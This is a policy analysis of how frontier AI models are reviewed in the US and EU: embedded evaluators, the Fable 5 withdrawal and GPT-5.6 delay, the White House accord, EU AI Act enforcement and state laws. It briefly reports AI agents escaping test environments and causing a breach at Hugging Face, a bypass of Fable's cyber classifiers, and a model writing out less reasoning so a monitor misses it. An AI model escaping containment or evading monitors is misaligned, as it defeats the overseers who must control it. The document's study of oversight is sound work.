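In September 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed putting outside assessors inside AI companies with access close to an employee's, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

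Anthropic also gave up its veto over what METR's team publishes about risks, incidents and practices. It can still require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may dispute them publicly without revealing the withheld material. This was a real concession, since Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

Most outside evaluators at Anthropic get less access than METR. The company is setting up three tiers of access, and by mid-October only METR was in the top one, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but, like those in the top tier, may publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started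 in the lowest tier by reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it model access and usage credits. METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in funding commitments over the six months to August. Anthropic, by contrast, is to fund Accenture's work directly, according to Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture seems to fail that test, because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic.

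METR also depends on Anthropic for the access it needs to do this work. The scheme is voluntary, and Anthropic chooses the evaluators. NDTV's account mentions no fixed term and nobody whose consent Anthropic would need to end the arrangement, so the company can presumably end it at any time. Doing so would embarrass Anthropic, which gives METR some protection. But METR might still lose access over a harsh finding, and it would know that while writing.

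Anthropic compared the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, thought the comparison worked against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners who draw on decades of established practice. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag, in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Bank examiners also have legal powers, whereas the terms NDTV describes let METR inspect and publish but give it no power to delay a training run or a release.

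OpenAI's version took longer, and its November agreements give evaluators access according to what each evaluation needs. This may work well for a planned test, but it is less suited to finding problems nobody has thought to test for, because evaluators have to justify a request before seeing the material.

### How long a serious review takes

Four person-months is not much effort for a decision of this size. Six people working one day a week for 13 weeks put in 78 working days. Working full time, the same six could have finished in 13 working days, or under three weeks, though in practice it would take longer because some steps depend on earlier ones and people need time to think.

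Anthropic finished training three internal models in July, August–September and September–October, very roughly one every six weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These dates matter more to a reviewer than public release dates because a developer can deploy a model internally before releasing it. A part-time review like that of DeepMind's case, if it began when one model finished training, would end after two more had finished.

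A full-time team could keep up. Doing 78 working days of review in six weeks would take 2.6 people. Barrett and colleagues completed only one round, and allowing for the developer's answer and a second look might double that to about five. Anthropic's August report covers four kinds of threat, so reviewing each at this depth would take about 21 people for one developer, not counting any testing. This estimate is crude, because much of one case would carry over to the next, which saves time, but confidential evidence would add to the reading. Even so, a government could afford a team of that size, though it would have more trouble finding that many people with the right skills.

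Access can also save a lot of time. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. The DeepMind review took more than five times as much effort, and its reviewers found gaps in an argument but could not establish whether the model was dangerous.

The reviews published so far have mostly been late, as the table shows.

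| Review | What it covered | Published | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues | DeepMind's 2025 case for Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 April 2026 | The case's four months had run out in 2025 |
| METR, sabotage | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 March 2026 | The model had been public for weeks |
| METR, automated R&D | Opus 4.6 and weaker models | 8 May 2026 | Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview |
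| METR, automated R&D | Anthropic's models of 15 July | 5 November 2026 | Two more models had finished training |

More staff would not fix all of this. METR sent Anthropic a first draft of its sabotage review after only two weeks, but it received the report when the model was already being released or in use. A reviewer who starts when the developer files its case will often judge the previous model, unless the developer has to wait for the review. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether reviewers should join earlier in development. Embedded evaluators could do that, and because they would already know the systems and staff when a case arrived, they would have only the new parts to check.

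## The US government's review of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the US government forced one frontier model off the market and delayed the public launch of another. Congress had passed no law on how officials should review a model, and an executive order the president issued that month made pre-release testing voluntary. Both models were on general release by 9 July. This account covers events up to early December 2026.

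### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 a week before Anthropic released Fable 5. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a classified process and a voluntary scheme. The process would measure the cyber capabilities of AI models, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would designate any model above a certain threshold a "covered frontier model". Under the scheme, a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get the model early.

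The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so officials would see a model some time before the public did. But the scheme covers only the release of models, and mainly their cyber capabilities. It does not cover training runs or a developer's internal use of a model, which is where OpenAI's problems in July and September began.

The order also puts no legal obligation on developers. It expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or pre-clearance. It also gives nobody a right to enforce its terms against the government, so a developer that had waited 30 days could not use it to sue for an answer. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three possible gaps: developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks.

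The order left agencies' existing legal powers alone, though, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

### Fable 5: withdrawn after three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. The same day, it gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for dangerous cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government was among the testers who together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch.

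At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models.

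Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who already knew about Mythos because large banks planned to use it. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the bypass. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave other models the same task, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it names could write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

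How serious this was depends on how the classifiers work. Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a request that slips past is still unlikely to do damage. The company calls this a safety margin, and said Amazon's technique only got through requests within it. If so, the classifier had failed, but an attacker gained nothing that older models did not already offer. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. Since the government gave no detailed reasons, outsiders can't compare Anthropic's assessment with the one that led to the order.

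The order's terms fit the legal tool better than they fit the danger. An American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one. The order also covered Mythos 5, which only trusted partners could use and had fewer safeguards to bypass.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also interrupts ordinary coding work more often. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after 19 days.

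The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's published commitments are to give the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, notify it quickly of significant bypasses, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a shared voluntary standard for the industry. In a post quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

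CAISI (now CAISSI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both sets "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, CAISI's view of the old safeguards seems to support Anthropic more than it supports the order. Techopedia credits CAISI with verifying the 99 percent figure, but Anthropic doesn't attribute the figure to CAISI in its post.

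### GPT-5.6: held back before launch

OpenAI was already discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration when Anthropic withdrew Fable, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Lutnick reportedly phoned Sam Altman to warn him not to release the model publicly without prior approval. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the 26 June release to a small group of partners. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) explains that OpenAI gave officials customers' names and the officials gave feedback on them.

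Quartz (2026) points out that this went beyond the June order, because the government was now shaping the list of customers for a model OpenAI was ready to launch. OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems.

OpenAI had tested the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, against its own Critical level for cyber capability. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one, so OpenAI judged that it did not reach that level. The company had also used 700,000 hours of processor time to attack its own system and planned two more weeks of testing by people. Those two weeks roughly match the length of the delay, so the government's request may have delayed OpenAI less than it seems.

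The public launch came on 9 July. ThreatCluster's *Government Review of OpenAI's Sol Model Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the review took 12 days and that OpenAI's engineers spoke directly with senior officials. OpenAI did not disclose how the government had evaluated the model or which experts took part.

OpenAI said the US government had raised no objections to the launch, according to AInauten's *OpenAI launches new system the Trump administration initially put on a leash* (2026). Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. Only days earlier, Lutnick had used the word "approve" about Fable. OpenAI's and the White House's statements can both be true, but outsiders can learn very little from them, because officials may raise no objection after testing a model thoroughly and being satisfied, or because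 they ran out of time. If the model later does harm, no official is on record as having approved the release.

CAISI's role is hard to establish. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* calls CAISI peripheral to both decisions. The developers' reports on Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6 list several vulnerabilities found by the UK's AISI and none found by CAISI, though CAISI may have found some and reported them privately.

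### Applying the six questions

Officials probably had enough access to judge whether someone could trick the model into helping with a cyberattack, because a tester can check this on the finished product without training data or internal logs. The government had tested Fable's safeguards before launch, and Anthropic worked with officials on the new classifier.

It also had people who could understand the results, including Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. But CAISI did not make the decisions. Transformer describes the Fable order as the outcome of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Bessent, the chief of staff Susie Wiles and the former AI adviser David Sacks. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities, and his office seems to have tested the model days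 before it went offline, but Transformer found little sign that the tests affected the outcome. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that CAISI's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of this period. Transformer's two sources said that testing continued. On either account, the government's deepest review had little connection to the decision.

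The weakest part of both episodes was the lack of an agreed standard for how bad a bypass must be before the government acts. One of Axios' sources thought that agreeing on one might have avoided the export controls. Anthropic has since proposed scoring a bypass on four points: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it.

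On Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. It might score high on the others, since Anthropic says the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The draft has no rule for combining the four scores, so an official who accepted all of Anthropic's facts would still have had to decide without guidance whether the model should stay on sale.

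The burden of proof fell on the developers. Anthropic had to change its product before selling it again, and OpenAI had to wait until officials were comfortable. Buhl and colleagues recommend the same starting point for safety cases. But a developer can meet this burden only if it knows what would be enough.

Ball made the strongest version of this objection, arguing that the executive order had in practice created a licensing system and that not even the administration knew what a company had to do to get a licence. In late June he predicted that officials would therefore refuse every request for a public release until they had a standard. He was wrong, because they allowed both models to be released within about two weeks, while the promised framework was still unfinished. His complaint that the requirements were unknown still holds, because nobody outside the process can say why officials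 changed their answers. Ball says he does not speak for OpenAI, and he accepts that the government's security concerns were legitimate.

Other critics object to the secrecy. CSET's *How did the government decide OpenAI’s frontier model was safe to release?* (2026) notes that its researcher Mina Narayanan contributed to an article on the lack of transparency in both reviews. Jonathan Iwry, of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the arrangement a "backdoor licensing regime". Without published criteria or a way to appeal, a government can favour one company over another without anyone being able to prove it.

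The government could stop a model in time, at least once the model was on sale. But its power to do so came from export law and had odd limits. The order on Fable applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees but would not have stopped its American staff from using the same model. It is also unclear whether a developer can release a model over the government's objections. The executive order allows it, but after Fable, a developer that did so would risk an export order the same evening. Helen Toner told Axios that any check before release will be under commercial pressure to finish quickly. She would prefer to assess the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter. The Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed later in July, supports her view. It came from agents that OpenAI was running itself, and a review of GPT-5.6's public launch would probably not have prevented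 it.

Anthropic has committed to lending staff and computing power to government testers. A small agency may have no other way to test a large model, but this makes it dependent on the company it is testing. The government also had interests of its own. It was in court with Anthropic over military use of the company's models when it issued the Fable order. OpenAI was reportedly considering giving the government a 5 percent stake, as part of a proposal that would cover other developers too. None of this proves that either decision was improper, but published reasons would have made impropriety easier to rule out.

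The government overrode Anthropic's judgement and delayed OpenAI's launch, so it did not simply defer to the developers. That alone does not make the reviews substantive, because a reviewer can also block a sound decision. The public record fits two explanations. If Anthropic's tests were right, the government withdrew a model over a capability that anyone could get elsewhere, but if Amazon had found something worse, officials caught a danger that weeks of testing had missed.

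### CAISI in late 2026

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A government technology loan brings this year's total to about $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do its work under the administration's AI plan. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who has sponsored a bill on CAISI, put the figure closer to $100 million.

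The previous section estimated that reviewing one Anthropic risk report in six weeks, at the depth of the DeepMind review, would take about 21 people. At an assumed $250,000 per person per year, including overheads, that team would cost more than $5 million a year, or half of CAISI's regular budget, to review one developer. Skilled people are also hard to hire at government salaries. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told Congress that the centre could use more resources and that the experts it needs can earn far more in private companies.

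CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. According to Transformer, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in April, four days after he started, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Fall, resigned after about three months. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reports that Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, then became acting director. He also runs CAISI's parent institute. CAISI still had no permanent director on 8 November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

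In June, when both episodes occurred, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Some findings about cyberattack techniques should stay secret, at least until developers have fixed the flaws. But a published summary would let outsiders compare what the testers found with what the government decided, which they cannot do now.

CAISI has also moved closer to the White House. In October the administration was planning to transfer three senior CAISI officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In November the Associated Press, citing two former government officials, reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

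There is a good argument for the move. CAISI's tests apparently had little influence in June because other people were making the decisions, and officials who work near those people may find it easier to be heard. The move could also bring more prominence and money. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need for it.

Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings that the industry dislikes. CAISI may already have had some of this access in June.

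Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months before the October report, or around April. If they accepted, their link to the White House did not give CAISI much influence over the Fable order. Closer contact might still help, but as long as CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether its findings reach decision-makers unchanged. Several bills in Congress would establish the centre in law.

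### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

GPT-6 Astra went through the government's voluntary review before its release in September. It was a harder case than GPT-5.6 because OpenAI had rated it Critical. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that Altman called the review a "productive process", almost exactly what he had said about GPT-5.6 in July. His praise shows that OpenAI found the process tolerable, but it is poor evidence of how hard officials tested the model. By October the administration had a framework for testing models before deployment, and CAISI had a role in it.

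On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord's layers of control. Each company monitors its models, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, and brings in an independent outside assessor. A committee of the board, or one alongside the board, oversees these controls.

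The accord covers models during training as well as after deployment, so it includes activities that the June order left out. But the companies do the reviewing themselves or pay others to do it. Logan Koepke, of the nonprofit Upturn, asked the Associated Press what role is left for government testing if the largest developers set up their own evaluations and hire their own evaluators.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal AI policy. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle the technology, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump's AI task force starts work*. The force warned companies that it would not tolerate late incident reports, and one of its leaders is building a system to receive them. The force discussed no new laws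 or rules at its first meeting.

Officials met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them. The date in the last row of the table is 120 days from the charter.

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Each company forms an internal team and hires an external auditor to monitor model safety |
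| 31 December 2026 | Companies announce how they will put internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Companies have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | An independent board committee meets to review compliance (the companies "will aim" for this) |
| About 12 February 2027 | The force's 120 days end |

The auditors would presumably check the companies against the standards, but they are due to start a month before the standards are due. The companies also write the standards themselves, so an auditor could find full compliance with a weak one. No date is set for sending the auditors' findings to the government.

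Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, has suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials keep the ability to verify compliance. "We're not just going to sit around and wait," he said in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. To verify compliance, officials would need people who can test models, and most of the US government's experience with such testing is at CAISI.

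## Reports and audits under EU and US state law

The European Union and several US states have imposed legal duties on frontier developers, though Congress has not. These laws mostly let the developer decide whether its risks are acceptable, then require it to tell a public body or the public how it decided. The EU's rules, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not require official approval before a release. This account covers events up to early December 2026.

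The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. A voluntary Code of Practice gives these developers one way to comply. Independent experts drafted the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* over nine months, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission's AI Office supervises them.

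### What a developer decides and reports

A developer that signs the Code first writes a Framework explaining how it will judge risk. For each main risk, it must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, and explain why these criteria keep the risk acceptable. It must include four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The Framework must also describe whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to go ahead with a model, but the developer may answer that they don't.

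Before releasing a model, the developer identifies how it could cause harm, tests it, estimates the likelihood and severity of that harm, and compares the result with its criteria for acceptable risk. It must leave a safety margin because, for example, testing may have missed some of the model's capabilities. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model's development, release or use only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must add safeguards or restrict the release, then assess the model again.

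The words "development" and "use" extend this promise to training and internal deployment. But the Code requires the full assessment only before release and after certain later changes. During training, a developer can run lighter tests at points it chooses, such as when the computing used reaches a given amount.

The developer then writes up its decision in a Safety and Security Model Report, which is close to a safety case. The report must contain "a detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable" and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, like the last row of Larch's table. The developer must also explain how it made the decision and whether outside evaluators influenced it. It includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Comparing samples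 from an old and a new test of Larch's model might show that the model now writes out less of its reasoning, which Larch's monitor test had missed.

Developers must give the AI Office the Model Report "by the time they place a model on the market", so it may arrive on the day of release. If the office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can delay the full report by up to 15 business days, or three weeks. It must then send an interim version without delay, with its reasons for proceeding and any major changes in the risk landscape. The test results behind those reasons can arrive up to three weeks after release, which is longer than the 12 days the US government took to review GPT-5.6.

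The office sees the Framework slightly earlier. A developer has to approve it internally at least two weeks before release and share it within five business days of approval, so the office has the criteria about a week before the first model is released.

After release, the developer updates the Model Report if something seriously undermines its justification. For its most capable models, it also does so at least every six months, with some exceptions. A serious incident or near miss involving "the model or a similar model" is one trigger for an update, so an accident with an unreleased model could oblige a developer to revise its case for a similar one already on sale. Developers also report serious incidents directly. They have five days after learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and two days if the model was involved in a serious disruption of critical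 infrastructure.

### What the Commission can do

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act (European Commission online edition), it can demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, either because the documents are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. An alert from the office's panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation.

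*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out the terms of access in July. The Commission can ask for the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its behaviour), its source code, the systems that host it and every level of access that employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. This protects the tests, because a developer that could watch them might prepare its next model for them.

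On paper, this access is wider than METR's at Anthropic, where model architecture is off limits. A developer that refuses it risks a fine. This is also a large change from the spring, when OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber but four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no access to Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*.

If the Commission finds a problem, it can ask the developer under Article 93 to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also require new safeguards, but only after its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". If the developer offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

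The July regulation also lets the Commission act faster by ordering interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this only if there is both an urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding (one based on a first look at the evidence) that the developer has broken the Act.

*Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million. A developer can be fined only if it broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and only after it has had a chance to see the preliminary findings and respond. The July regulation gives it at least 21 days to respond.

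| Question about a release | Answer under the Act and the Code |
|---|---|
| Must the developer do anything first? | Yes: finish its assessment, decide that the risk is acceptable and write the report |
| Must an official approve the release? | No |
| What if the AI Office does not respond? | The developer may release the model |
| Can the Commission stop the release? | Yes, but it has to act on its own initiative and show grounds |

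The burden of proof is therefore split between the developer, which has to justify its decision in writing, and the Commission, which has to build a case against a weak justification while the model is on sale.

### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, it asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

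On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained to journalists that the Commission still did not know how many incidents there had been or which had happened in Europe, even though both companies had filed incident reports. It had learned of some from the press. Virkkunen added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. Stricter reporting rules can't fix that, because a developer can only report what it has noticed. Anthropic took from January to August to discover one such break-in (see the section on outside reviews).

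The answers arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the answers.

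Any proceedings may depend on whether the Act applied to the incidents. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so specialists doubt that it covers these cases, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as at Hugging Face. On this reading, the Commission can examine a developer's containment only after it fails, so it could not examine Larch's decision to resume its run until the model escaped again and did damage in Europe.

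EU law may cover internal deployment more easily than training. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model also counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal uses does not cover models with systemic risk. A frontier developer that runs its own coding agent on an unreleased model might therefore already have to report to the EU, although a court would have to settle how far this rule extends.

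The AI Office also needs people who can use its powers. In 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the office's AI Safety unit to 100 staff. They admired the existing staff but wanted the Commission to recruit faster and pay more, as the UK's AISI does. A reliable count of the unit's current technical staff is hard to find. The office can also call on a lead scientific adviser and a panel of 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building its own secure test environments.

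At the earlier estimate of about 21 reviewers per developer, even a unit of 100 people could handle only four or five developers if it did nothing else. The drafters expected the rules to cover between five and 15 developers.

### Four state laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using over 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a report with each new model. Every three months, or on another schedule they arrange, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use of their models. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to that office.

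The office has to review the incident reports and, from 2027, publish an anonymised summary each year. It does not have to judge the frameworks or reply to the summaries developers send it, and it cannot delay a model's release. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including from a developer that fails to follow its own framework.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is largely modelled on SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office to oversee the developers and report on them annually. The office is within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Because the department is used to examining banks, it might in time do more than collect developers' documents.

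The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a court might have had to decide whether a model was safe enough. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have the attorney general license private bodies to certify the models of developers that volunteered. Licensing would be based on the bodies' plans for assessing risk. The state would oversee the certifiers and could revoke their licences. In return for being certified, a developer would get a defence against some lawsuits over harm its model had caused. A final statute could differ from the 2025 bill on each of these points. The legal defence matters most, because it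 would give a private certificate official weight. People harmed by a model could find it harder to win in court even if its certifier had been too lenient, and developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient certifier.

Unlike SB 53, Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits every year from 2028. At Anthropic's recent pace of about one new model every six weeks, eight or nine models would appear between audits. Yearly audits are therefore better suited to checking a company's standing procedures than its decision about any single model.

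### Following a framework and having a good one

An auditor can check whether a developer followed its framework, or judge whether the framework and the resulting decision were good enough. The two tasks take different skills and can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose Larch's framework requires staff to plant 200 escape attempts before restarting a run, but doesn't specify which version of the model to use. If staff used an older version, an auditor checking compliance would still pass Larch after counting the attempts and looking at the signatures. An auditor judging adequacy would fail Larch because the test didn't show what the monitor catches now.

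The reverse can also happen. A developer with excellent safeguards that published its framework a week late has broken the law without endangering anyone.

Compliance audits have advantages. Two competent auditors will usually agree on whether a company ran a test, but they might disagree about whether a 2 percent chance of escape is acceptable. A court can also enforce a promise more easily than a disputed judgement about risk. These audits would also catch a developer that skips steps when it is in a hurry, and many bad decisions may happen that way.

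But developers have a reason to promise less if the state punishes them for breaking their promises. A framework that requires "appropriate testing" is almost impossible to violate. Developers can also rewrite a framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause. SB 53 requires a developer to publish and justify a material change within 30 days, but not to convince anyone that the change is wise. The auditors that companies agreed to hire under the White House accord have the same weakness, because the companies write the standards.

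The EU's Code makes this harder to exploit. It requires developers to use at least state-of-the-art methods for testing models and to show why their criteria keep the risk acceptable. A Commission official could therefore argue that a weak framework is itself a breach. Martino Lena (2026) is less optimistic, arguing in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the office still enforces rules whose key terms the developers partly define. Someone at the company decides what counts as safe and when to stop testing, without having to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public list of such choices, so officials and outsiders can see what each developer chose without the law dictating the answer.

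### Whether filing amounts to ratification

A critic could argue that laws like these approve releases by inaction. The developer files its report, no official objects, and the model goes on sale, just as it would have if the report had been poor. The timing in the EU's Code supports this argument, because officials have little chance to object before release if the report arrives with the model.

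The charge of ratification is unfair in one respect, because under a law that only requires filing, the state approves nothing. A developer sued over a disaster could not claim that California had accepted its framework. The larger danger is that the public will assume a filed report has been checked.

Supporters of filing laws would reply that published commitments make later enforcement possible. Under SB 53, a company that abandons a safety measure it committed to may have broken the law, whereas without a published commitment it would face only public disappointment. Publication also helps the state catch misleading claims. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. An attorney general could therefore at least investigate a claim like the one METR disputed about Anthropic's staff survey.

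Europe's first four months partly support this reply. The law let the Commission put binding questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Commission had incident reports to start from. But the breach at Hugging Face happened in July, and in early December the Commission was still only planning formal proceedings. In between, it had no say when OpenAI restarted its largest training run, released Astra, and, after another escape, paused and resumed training again.

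The prospect of later enforcement can still influence developers' earlier decisions, depending on how likely they are to get caught and how serious the consequences would be. California's $1 million penalty is probably too small to change a large developer's mind about a release, though the publicity might. A European fine of 3 percent of turnover could matter much more. Neither helps with irreversible harms, which are the ones people most want reviewed in advance.

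The Commission can already use an interim measure to keep a model off the market before its release. To do so in time, officials would need to see the developer's reasoning before the release date. If the Code required the Model Report a month before release, the office would at least have a chance to read it and object, though the developer could still release the model without the office's consent.

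## Nuclear power and offshore oil: regulators that must consent

For decades, operators in some British industries have had to write a safety case and get a regulator's agreement before they can proceed. AI law so far has no such rule. One nuclear decision resembles the problem of resuming a paused training run. In 2018, inspections found more cracks in the core of a reactor at Hunterston B, in Scotland, than its safety case allowed, and the regulator had to decide whether the reactor could run again.

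### How the nuclear regulator works

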